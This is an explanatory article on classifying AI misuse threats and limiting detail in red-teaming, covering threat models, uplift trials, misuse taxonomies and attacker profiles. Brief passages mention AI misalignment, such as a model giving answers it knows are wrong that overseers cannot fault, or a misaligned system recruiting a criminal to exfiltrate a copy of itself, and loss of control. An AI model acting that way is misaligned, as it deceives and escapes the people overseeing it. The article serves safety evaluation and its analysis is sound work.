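# Classifying AI misuse threats and limiting detail in safety red-teaming

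## What is AI misuse, and why can testing for it create a hazard of its own?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write letters in a supplier's name, or a hacker might have it look for weak points in a hospital's network. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test systems for misuse, usually before release. Companies and governments then base release decisions partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). To find out whether a system would help someone cause serious harm, testers have to describe the harmful act fairly well, and a good description may also help someone who wants to carry it out.

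### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

AI systems can also do harm that no user wanted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent. In misalignment, the AI system does, and it knowingly acts against what its developer intended, for instance by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that its overseers cannot fault. In a mistake, nobody has bad intent. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harms that arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. Sorting harms this way is practical because the remedies differ. Vetting customers, for example, helps against fraudsters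 but would not stop the agent from overloading the power line.

Misuse doesn't require a malfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the system may be following its user's instructions perfectly, because the harmful aim came from the user. Doing what people ask is much of what makes a model useful, but making it better at this doesn't by itself protect against misuse.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that misuse and misalignment can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both. Their definition of misuse also requires that the harm go against the developer's wishes, which oddly excludes misuse by the developer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) counts designers among the people who might misuse a very capable system, since they could build it to be easy for themselves to misuse. Bengio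 and colleagues define malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. This broader definition seems better, even if a company's own tests will tend to focus on its customers.

### A threat model for a joinery firm

Before testing, a tester needs a threat model, which is an explicit account of who might cause which harm, by what route, with what resources and with what help from AI. Shah and colleagues want it to describe the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each.

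Invoice fraud is a safe example because banks already explain it to the public. UK Finance, the trade body of British banks, describes the scam in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). A criminal persuades a victim who means to pay a genuine supplier to send the money to a different account, often by claiming that the supplier's bank details have changed. Pellow Joinery, an invented company, has thirty employees and a monthly bill from a timber merchant. Its threat model might read as follows.

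| Part of the threat model | Entry for Pellow Joinery |
|---|---|
| Who | Two people working for profit, with no contact inside the firm and poor written English |
| Harm | One payment goes astray, perhaps £23,000 |
| Route | They pose as the timber merchant and announce new bank details |
| Resources | A few hundred pounds, a few weeks, and whatever both companies publish about themselves |
| Help from AI | Fluent letters, and quick answers if the bookkeeper has questions |
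| What stands in the way | The bookkeeper rings the merchant on a number already on file |

The £23,000 is the average loss per business case in 2025, calculated from UK Finance's totals of £28.0 million and 1,217 cases. The other entries are invented, but each changes what a tester would measure. If the two fraudsters were a retired accountant and a copywriter, fluent letters would add little to what they could already do. A tester who forgets the phone call may spend a week grading letters that would fail without it.

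What she wants to know is the uplift: how much better a person does the task with the AI system than without it. A schematic formula in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows what this depends on:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

The left side is what the person can do with the AI's help. It depends on the person's unaided capability, the AI's capability, and X, the outside access available to the two together. Uplift is the difference between the left side and the person's unaided capability. Nobody has calibrated the function, and the AI's help does not always improve what a person can do, since an unreliable model can waste a novice's time. The function is still a useful reminder that we can't judge how dangerous a model is without specifying who is using it and what else they have access to.

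Crime statistics are a poor substitute for measuring uplift. UK Finance's figures for invoice and mandate scams fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and from 4,721 cases to 2,305, the lowest on record, while chatbots became common. The fall could mean that AI gives these criminals no help, or that it helps them but defences improved faster. UK Finance credits the banks' spending on prevention and customer education.

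American figures have a different flaw, which is that they probably understate AI's share of losses, though nobody knows by how much. Business email compromise, the nearest American category, cost $3 billion in 2025 according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts the losses involving AI at a little over $30 million, or about one per cent. But a complaint enters the AI count only if the victim mentioned AI, according to the trade news site PPC Land, and most victims can't tell whether AI wrote the message.

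### Three questions for sorting misuse

A case like Pellow Joinery's can be classified by the domain of the harm, the threat actor trying to cause it, and the model capability they use. Here the domain is fraud, the threat actor is a pair of small-time criminals, and the capability is writing tailored business letters. These can vary independently. If an intelligence officer used the same capability to try to get a password from a foreign ministry, the domain would be cyber operations and the actor would be a state, but the capability would be unchanged.

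The capability is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Real timber merchants do change banks, and they write to their customers to announce it. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in computer security, where attackers and defenders both want tools that find software flaws automatically. If a developer removes such a capability from a model, legitimate users lose it too.

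### Three kinds of test

The easiest way to look for a dangerous capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with standard scoring, usually automated. For the fraud case, it might consist of three hundred requests for misleading letters, scored by how many the model writes. Benchmarks are easy to repeat on the next model. Bengio and colleagues cite one on which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also warn that models can use shortcuts to find the right option in a multiple-choice test. Even a score obtained without shortcuts describes only the model, while a threat model is about a person using it.

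Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary. A fraud investigator might spend a day trying to get usable help from a model, changing approach whenever it refuses, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. According to Shah and colleagues, capability tests show whether a model needs safeguards, and red-teaming shows whether those safeguards are good enough. Its weakness is that the results depend heavily on who does the testing, what instructions they have and how long they spend. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

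An uplift trial measures the gap in the formula directly by comparing how participants do on a task with the AI system and with only the internet or some other baseline. At Pellow Joinery's scale, volunteers would write letters with and without a chatbot, and bookkeepers who had agreed to take part would mark the ones they would have acted on. In biology, Bengio and colleagues report that the first such trials found small effects or none, mostly short of statistical significance. Those trials had few participants, who may not have been typical. A later trial found that AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help, though on proxy tasks, which are harmless jobs that call for similar skills. Uplift trials come closest to answering the question that matters, but they are expensive. Their results also go out of date as models improve, so the early null results are weak evidence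 about current systems.

### How a test can become a hazard

All three methods need a realistic account of the harm. Giving one for invoice fraud is safe, since banks publish the trick to protect people from it. But if a tester fills in the same table with the same care for the release of a pathogen, the entries name an agent, the stages at which an untrained person would fail, the kind of help that would get them through, and the defences that might stop them. Those entries properly specify a test, but they also make up a fair part of a plan for releasing the pathogen.

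The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, acknowledges in its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reporting on such tests may increase the risks they examine. It proposes disclosure tiers under which developers would share fully specified threat models only with trusted contacts and keep those for the gravest threats mostly private. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish what they find, may also inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

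The vocabulary for this problem predates today's chatbots. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, which do damage in other ways and have other remedies. The paper catalogues these hazards but expressly does not try to judge how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. It therefore provides no evidence about how much information anyone should withhold.

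One of those names is the attention hazard, the risk that drawing attention to an idea does harm even when every fact in it was already public. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to hurt people, and someone who wants to do so must work out which are worth pursuing. Experts who meet to discuss the most worrying ones have done part of that work for him, and the better they focus on real weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. This description fits threat modelling well. The argument also weakens the common defence that the material is already on the internet, because a fact is easier to find once an expert has singled it out from thousands of others.

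Taken too strictly, the argument would rule out most warnings, including the ones that teach bookkeepers to pick up the phone. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression signals to an adversary that the hidden information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A more workable distinction is between knowing that something is possible and knowing how to do it. Knowing that criminals pose as suppliers protects Pellow Joinery, while knowing how to word a letter that survives the bookkeeper's questions mainly helps the criminals. The second kind of knowledge is operational detail, which is information specific enough to help someone carry out a harmful act. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of unsafe output from AI models that reason step by step, shows one way to apply the distinction.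 Its examples leave out procedures, concrete materials and ways of evading controls, but keep the model's name, the type of failure and enough context for a reader to see what went wrong.

The distinction is blurry because it depends on the reader. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous without any details. He argues that the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that others can learn the effort is feasible just from the news that someone has succeeded. A sentence that is background to a novice may supply what a specialist was missing. So an author cannot decide what is safe to print without a threat model, meaning a view about the likely attacker.

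Testers can fail in two ways. One is to be so vague that the result cannot inform a decision. "We tested for fraud and found low risk" is useless to a regulator who does not know which kind of fraudster the testers had in mind or what they compared the model with. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the domain of risk named in the instructions changed red-teaming findings by about as much as the choice of model did. A short list of harms therefore reflects the instructions as well as the model, and an exercise cannot rule out harms that testers were not told to look for. Navaie (2026) observes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety claims concern what a system cannot be made to do, while ordinary AI research only has to show what a system can do. Safety claims are therefore demanding, and outsiders can hardly check them without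 seeing what the testers tried.

The other failure is a test or report that spreads what it warns about, for example through a leaked set of questions or a paper that prints the exact request that worked. Adding detail to fix vagueness increases this risk. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* acknowledges that releasing instructions word for word may carry a risk of misuse, but maintains that safety teams, regulators and reviewers cannot interpret the headline figures without knowing what the testers were told to do. The conflict hardly arises with invoice fraud, so Pellow Joinery could share its threat model openly. With a pathogen, the people who most need the details to judge the test are a small group, and everyone else has to take some of the result on trust.

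## How are misuses sorted by domain, and why do the lists differ?

Published lists of misuse domains run from four entries to two dozen, and they differ in how they treat the same misuse. The letters to Pellow Joinery are easy to label as fraud, but fraud is a heading of its own on one list, appears alongside arson and labour trafficking on another, and is missing from a third. The lists differ mainly because people make them for different jobs, such as surveying a literature, studying incidents or deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and each job involves counting a different thing.

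### Lists for surveying and for learning from cases

The longest list is the AI Risk Repository, a database that a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiles from other lists. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted each risk as its original author presented it and then classified it in two ways.

Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. In misuse, a human usually causes the harm intentionally after release. Each question also has an "other" category for unclear entries. Intention separates misuse from accident, so the 31% of entries marked "other" on intention can't be classed as either.

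Their domain taxonomy has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

"Malicious actors and misuse" has three subdivisions: disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Pellow Joinery's fraudsters belong in the last, which is broad enough to include students who plagiarise and people who make humiliating sexual images.

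The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4 in December 2025, with over 1,700 coded risks. Version 1, in August 2024, had about 770 from 43 documents. The growth came from adding documents, so it isn't evidence that AI has become more dangerous. When the database held 1,612 entries, the three misuse subdivisions accounted for 6%, 5% and 5% of them. These shares reflect how much authors had written about each subject, not how often such misuse happens.

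Other researchers started with misuse that had already happened. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases from media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. They sorted these by tactic, meaning the way somebody exploited or attacked an AI system. Tactics include impersonating a real person and running accounts for invented people. Nearly nine in ten cases exploited the systems' ordinary abilities, such as imitating a voice. The rest were attacks on the AI systems themselves, mostly by researchers demonstrating a weakness, and only two were real-world compromises.

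The same tactics appear in different domains. Impersonation appeared 22 times in scams and 20 times in attempts to sway public opinion. A company building a detector for cloned voices has good reason to group these cases together, because one detector might work for both, while a fraud squad would want to keep them separate.

The nine-in-ten finding is now dated, and the press was an uneven source even then. Marchal and colleagues warn that journalists favour sensational cases and may never learn of covert misuse. Their study counted roughly 250 uses of a tactic, of which only three had a cyberattack as their goal.

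A company that runs a model sees misuse that newspapers would rarely learn of. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company found among users of its model Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven harm areas are hacking and other cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

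Anthropic's view also has gaps. Its seven headings don't include one for nonconsensual sexual images, which are common in the cases of Marchal and colleagues, perhaps because people make such images with other companies' models. Anthropic does include distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and objects to rivals doing this covertly and on an industrial scale. Anyone else's list might well omit it, since the immediate victim is Anthropic itself. Anthropic also picked its cases for being notable and new, so the number under each heading doesn't show how common that misuse is.

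### Lists that lead to a decision

Lists get much shorter when each entry creates work. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code applies to the models that pose systemic risks, and it specifies four such risks for every signatory to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and accidents
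- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, so it is mostly not misuse. The list is a minimum, because signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four.

Frontier safety frameworks, developers' policies linking capability levels to tests and safeguards, are similarly selective. They usually cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and often AI that could automate AI research. The overlap with the Code is partly deliberate. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its example framework for an imaginary developer mainly on the Code and secondarily on elements common to existing company policies.

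Each domain in these frameworks has a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has promised to act, so every extra domain means more tests and perhaps more safeguards. The frameworks leave out invoice fraud because losses of £23,000 at a time are far from catastrophic. Prioritising catastrophes is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, but the omission is not evidence that models can't help fraudsters.

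MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, created the AILuminate benchmark to grade chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines twelve hazards in three groups.

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- Nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy
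- Contextual: sexual content and specialised advice, which may be harmless in some products

The official test has 12,000 prompts, a thousand for each hazard, and the score is the percentage of answers that break the rules. For most crimes, an answer may describe the crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. Fraud belongs under nonviolent crimes. Some hazards involve no misuse. For example, a chatbot breaks the rules if it gives medical advice without a disclaimer, even to someone who only wants to get better.

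MLCommons has since added French to the benchmark, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported. MLCommons also has a draft version for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Both extensions keep the same twelve hazard categories.

| List | What counts as one unit | Main classes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues | A risk, as one document describes it | 7 domains with 24 subdomains | Surveying the literature |
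| Cases of Marchal and colleagues | A tactic in a reported case | 10 tactics that exploit a system's abilities, plus attacks on systems | Learning how people misuse AI |
| September 2026 report by Anthropic | An operation by one actor or group | 7 harm areas | Detecting and stopping abuse |
| EU Code and frontier safety frameworks | A threshold in one domain | 4 specified risks in the Code | Deciding when a model needs safeguards |
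| AILuminate, by Ghosh and colleagues | One answer to one prompt | 12 hazards | Grading chatbots |

The choice of unit can greatly change the apparent size of a problem. Anthropic's report describes an app studio that ran more than twenty dating apps on which most of the "people" were Claude. Anthropic counts this as one operation, but counting messages would give about 2.36 million in two weeks, sent to at least 25,000 people. A claim that some percentage of AI misuse is fraud therefore means very little unless we know the unit.

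### One procurement operation under five lists

Another case in Anthropic's report is harder to classify. A person who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included oxygen systems for aircrew and encryption technology. The work also included a separate contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit.

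Claude looked up suppliers and middlemen, drafted requests for quotations in three languages and prepared tender documents. It also worked with browser agents that collected prices and links for about forty items per tender. Much of this is routine purchasing work, but the emails to suppliers concealed who the goods were for.

Anthropic files the case under conventional weapons, though it notes that this actor did not use Claude to develop weapons. For some orders, it could not confirm that the end customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry. The label therefore rests on a judgement about who wanted the goods and why, and depends little on the kind of help given.

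Under the AI Risk Repository's causal categories, the case would clearly be human, intentional and after release. Its domain is less clear. The closest subdivision covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but the deception of suppliers would also fit under fraud and scams. The repository classifies risks from published lists, not events, so the case would enter only if somebody published a list that included buying military goods with AI help.

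Marchal and colleagues would probably have recorded the tactic "scaling and amplification", which includes automating a workflow. The disguised buyer might also count as falsification, their term for fabricating or falsely representing evidence. Neither label indicates a military purpose, and none of the goals in their data concerns supplying an army.

The case doesn't fit any of the Code's four risks. It involved aircrew oxygen, which isn't a CBRN weapon, and the purchase of encryption technology, which isn't a network attack. It also wouldn't come near a typical capability threshold, because the model was doing office work. A developer could properly assess every domain in its framework and still have no test that resembles this operation.

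Nearly every answer would pass under AILuminate. Helping somebody evade trade controls might count as enabling a nonviolent crime, although the standard's examples, which range from money laundering to hacking, don't include sanctions. But a reader could not identify any crime enabled by a polite email asking for a price.

Depending on the list, the same conduct is therefore a weapons case, an automated workflow, possibly a fraud, or not included. Each result follows fairly directly from what the list counts.

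### Can one request have a domain?

Anthropic says this kind of activity is hard to catch because the requests seem "individually mundane". Suppose a university laboratory and the Moscow buyer both ask Claude to write to a distributor for the price and delivery date of the same sensor. The two requests could be identical, word for word. One is part of a weapons case because of where the sensor will end up, and the text doesn't include that, so even a perfect filter that saw only the text could not distinguish them.

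Some requests in the same operation were easier to recognize as misuse. The buyer also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer could tell what was going on from one such request, which would also help explain the innocent-looking ones.

A request's subject matter can also reveal its domain. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that involved altering a virus. The request alone made it clear that the work was biological and risky. The purpose was still unclear, because similar research could lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous pathogen. Anthropic investigated further partly because the researchers were to do the work at a military institute.

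A domain label therefore suits a single request only if the subject is itself unusual and dangerous, or if the user reveals the purpose. Otherwise the label belongs to the whole operation, and a reviewer can assign it only after seeing many requests together, along with some information about the account. Procurement is an extreme case, but other operations are also hard to identify from one request. In the dating-app fraud, the operator's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception. A group in Yemen developing missile guidance software split its work across sessions, so that no single session showed the full aim.

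This limits what we can learn from tests that grade one answer at a time. MLCommons restricts AILuminate to a single prompt and a single response, and excludes hazards that take a longer context to appear. Ghosh and colleagues also tell graders to assume benign intent when the text is truly ambiguous. That rule is reasonable for a single answer, but it almost guarantees that the Moscow buyer's emails pass. A good grade is still useful evidence that the chatbot refuses many plain requests for harmful help, but it is poor evidence about organised misuse. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the consortium is also working on a standard for evaluating agents, which would at least involve longer pieces of work.

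If a developer compensated by treating every procurement request as suspect, the model would refuse far more honest buyers than dishonest ones, because exporters, hospitals and universities send such requests all the time. Anthropic similarly argues that filters alone can't separate good from bad uses in advanced biology, and that companies also need to know something about the user and the institution.

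### What makes a classification good?

A good classification has classes that don't overlap, a place for every case, and definitions clear enough that different people sort the same case the same way. None of the five lists clearly meets all three criteria, though some makers have checked their lists more than others have.

The AI Risk Repository lists weapons and cyberattacks both under malicious actors and misuse and under AI system safety. The second listing is in a subdomain for AI with dangerous capabilities, whose definition expressly allows for harm by malicious people. A warning that terrorists might use a very capable model could go in either place, so counting only the misuse domain will probably miss some misuse risks.

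One remedy is to let a case have several labels. Marchal and colleagues did this with tactics, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* does it with thirteen categories of harm. The initiative warns that the tracker's counts overlap as a result. Adding them up therefore doesn't give the number of incidents. For real incidents, several labels still seem better than forcing a choice, because an operation can be both fraud and weapons procurement.

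AILuminate handles overlap less well, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever writes a prompt assigns it to a hazard, and any bad answer is scored under that hazard. But a prompt about defamation might produce an answer that helps with a crime without defaming anyone. The people marking answers decide only whether an answer is unacceptable under any of the twelve hazards. A poor defamation grade therefore reflects how a system responds to defamation prompts, which is slightly different from its tendency to defame.

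Slattery and colleagues have done the most on coverage. They started from an existing classification and kept revising it until it fit the risks in their database. Their source documents covered eight of the resulting 24 subdomains on average, and the best covered 19, which is a good reason not to treat any single list as complete. But their method only covers risks that somebody has already written down. Other categories come from experience, as when Anthropic reported weapons development as a new category of misuse since its previous threat report in November 2025.

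Full coverage matters less for the Code and the frontier safety frameworks because their short lists are meant to concentrate effort on the gravest harms. Readers may forget this and misread a statement that a model is below every threshold. Such a statement covers only the domains that have thresholds, and the procurement case shows how much can happen outside them.

Consistent use is the most neglected of the three, and it is fairly cheap to measure. Two people sort the same cases separately, and then compare. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because two people who both call most cases fraud will often agree by luck. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa:

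$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two analysts sort 100 cases into fraud and not fraud. Each calls 70 of them fraud, and they agree on 80 cases. They would agree on about 58 by chance, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, so the agreement is much weaker than 80% suggests. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

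Two members of Marchal's group reviewed each media report independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The main text doesn't report how often they agreed before those discussions, so we can't tell whether two other people using the same definitions would have sorted the cases similarly. To train the AI models that score AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues had three people judge each sampled answer and took the majority view. These people judged whether an answer broke the rules, so their judgements don't show whether people agree on the hazard category. Ghosh and colleagues also say that the instructions for annotators need to be clearer, and that mistakes by the automated scorer are probably the largest source of error in the grades.

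Anthropic's seven areas are headings in a report, while the Code's four risks are categories that independent experts drafted with the Commission's backing. A formal test of whether analysts apply either list the same way would become useful once people started comparing figures across companies, though it may seem excessive before then. A rise in "weapons" cases at one developer might only mean that its analysts use the word more freely. The Moscow buyer would be a good case to include, provided that every analyst received the same file. An analyst who saw only the emails to suppliers would probably disagree with one who also saw the briefings to the director, however good their definitions were.

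## How should a possible attacker be described?

The uplift a test finds depends on how skilled the testers assume an attacker is. In a trial from March 2026, Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities had novices answer questions on biosecurity, some with the help of leading AI models and some with only an internet search. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. A virologist would probably have known many of the answers already, so the trial can't show how much the same models would help her.

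Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites this trial and argues that developers should specify the attacker before they test. Otherwise, two laboratories may believe they have measured the same risk when they measured changes from different baselines. The work, a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It is mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. These developers can't recall a model or watch how people use it, so they have to think about attackers before release.

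### What twelve developers write about attackers

Zhang copied out every phrase describing an attacker in the safety frameworks of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The most precise description comes from Magic, an American AI company, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Meta writes of "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" but doesn't say how much money or training that means. OpenAI in places refers just to "terrorists" and "professional hackers". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either kind of harm, and Anthropic and xAI describe none for cyberattacks.

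Even when developers describe a possible attacker, they label skill levels differently. OpenAI would count someone with a bachelor's degree in biology as a "novice", its term for anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of a "medium-skilled" actor. If both companies announced that their models gave low-skilled people little help, OpenAI's statement would cover the biology graduate, but Microsoft's might not.

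The survey covers only the published policies. A developer that names no attacker there may still name one in its test plans or in the document it publishes with each model, but outsiders can't check the tests against the policy. Leaving the attacker vague also does little for safety, because an attacker's education and budget reveal almost nothing about how to carry out an attack. Zhang is more worried about companies outside the survey. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little about which attackers they fear, although they have the least control over their models after release.

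### One ladder and a set of labels

Security specialists had ways of describing attackers long before these policies. RAND, an American research organisation, set out five "operational capacity" levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to help AI companies decide how well to guard a model against theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same levels to the theft of research ideas.

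| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal equipment |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access |
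| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

The levels rank individual operations, so a capable gang's half-hearted attempt on a low-priority victim is rated OC2. RAND treats the levels' titles only as examples, and the definitions take precedence.

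RAND deliberately simplified by combining funding, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale, on which each level includes everything below it. This suits a company deciding how strong its defences should be. OC3, for example, groups a disgruntled employee with a ten-person gang because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, defending against either takes a comparable investment. That reason doesn't apply to a misuse test, since a model might help the employee and the gang in completely different ways.

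STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format security teams use to exchange information about attackers. By Zhang's count, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2021) lists twelve types of attacker, such as criminal, hacker and terrorist. It also lists seven roles, including sponsor and malware author, and seven levels of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic".

The STIX sophistication grades measure only skill. According to *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, from an earlier version of STIX, a highly skilled attacker may have few resources, while someone with minimal skill may have those of an organised crime ring. Neither fits well on RAND's ladder. But STIX labels are tags for sharing reports, and a tester who reads "advanced" still doesn't know how many people to recruit for a trial or how long to give them.

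### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's own scheme separates skill from resources, as STIX does, and grades each on a scale. A profile consists of one tier for each of six attributes. Zhang chose the attributes by looking for concerns that recur in four sources: RAND's levels, a separate RAND report on AI agents in biology, an American analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and the Cyber Kill Chain, a seven-stage model of a cyberattack from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

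| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Where the tiers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Basic: uses existing interfaces. Intermediate: runs a model independently. Advanced: builds workflows around models. Expert: alters a model's weights. Pioneer: goes beyond what the field thought possible | STIX sophistication grades, checked against AI courses |
| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed. Aware: can follow a protocol. Educated: can plan an approach. Skilled: carries out and troubleshoots work alone. Authoritative: innovates | Research on how people acquire skills and on tacit knowledge |
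| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one to four people who do everything. Group: about 4–12 with an informal leader. Specialized: 12–30 with defined roles. Structured: 30–100 under central command. Institutional: over 100, with knowledge that outlasts any member | A model of terrorist organisations, applied to 254 cases |
| Operational infrastructure | General: what anyone can get. Privileged: restricted resources that someone else controls. Dedicated: the attacker's own. Extensive: large, lasting facilities | Breaks in access, control and scale, partly from a method for analysing cyber intrusions |
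| Financial capacity | Under $1,000. Up to $50,000. Up to $1 million. Up to $10 million. Above that | Costs of past terrorist and criminal operations |
| Time horizon | Under a day. Up to a week. Up to a month. Up to six months. Longer | Planning times of terrorists and time intruders spent inside networks |

The 29 tiers allow 12,500 different profiles. Every attribute describes what an attacker can do. Zhang deliberately leaves out identity and affiliation, and there is no row for motive.

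Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that people can't fully write down, such as the feel for what has gone wrong when a procedure fails. Studies of past weapons programmes found that a lack of tacit knowledge held the programmes back. Someone who has read widely may still lack the tacit knowledge to do the work, and a model that mostly supplies text might help that person much more or much less than someone who has it.

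Little evidence supports the highest money tiers. Zhang relies mainly on a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices. The main historical case for the highest tier, which Zhang calls preliminary, is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that spent roughly $69 million on its sarin programme.

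The time tiers combine two quantities that aren't really comparable. An American database of terrorism had usable dates for 272 of its 1,360 cases, and in a quarter of those 272 the planning took 20 days or less. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the security company Mandiant's finding that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection. Zhang acknowledges that one source covers preparation and the other covers the intrusion itself. Detection also depends on the defender, so a short stay may mean only that the victim had good security. The tiers are still useful for stating an assumption, but they shouldn't be treated as estimates of how long attackers usually take.

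### Two attackers under one label

Suppose two fictional criminal groups both want to break into companies' networks and demand money for not publishing what they find. One consists of four former colleagues with $700 between them. The other is Ostrel Services, a company with 45 staff and wealthy backers.

| Attribute | Four former colleagues | Ostrel Services |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: they type questions into a chatbot | Expert: one team retrains open-weight models |
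| Prior domain knowledge | Skilled: one of them tested companies' defences for six years | Aware: most staff follow written instructions |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: no leader and no fixed roles | Structured: departments under a director |
| Operational infrastructure | General: laptops and home broadband | Dedicated: its own servers |
| Financial capacity | Minimal: $700 | High: $3 million |
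| Time horizon | Enduring: evenings for eight months | Expedient: a week per victim |

Ostrel and the four colleagues are both criminals in STIX terms and "non-state actors" in OpenAI's framework. Someone summarizing them might call both moderately capable. RAND's levels don't separate them well either. Although Ostrel has millions, its quick operation against one company could rank as OC2, because the levels are based on what a single operation uses. The four colleagues have the budget of OC1, the skill of OC2 and more time than either level allows for.

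The full profiles call for different tests. The colleagues are short of labour, so a tester would want to know whether a model, asked in plain language, can do work that their one expert has no time for. Ostrel has plenty of labour but little understanding of the networks it attacks, so the tester would check whether the model can supply that understanding, including after Ostrel has retrained it. A model might help Ostrel a great deal but be of little use to the colleagues. The profile also affects how large a budget the test needs.

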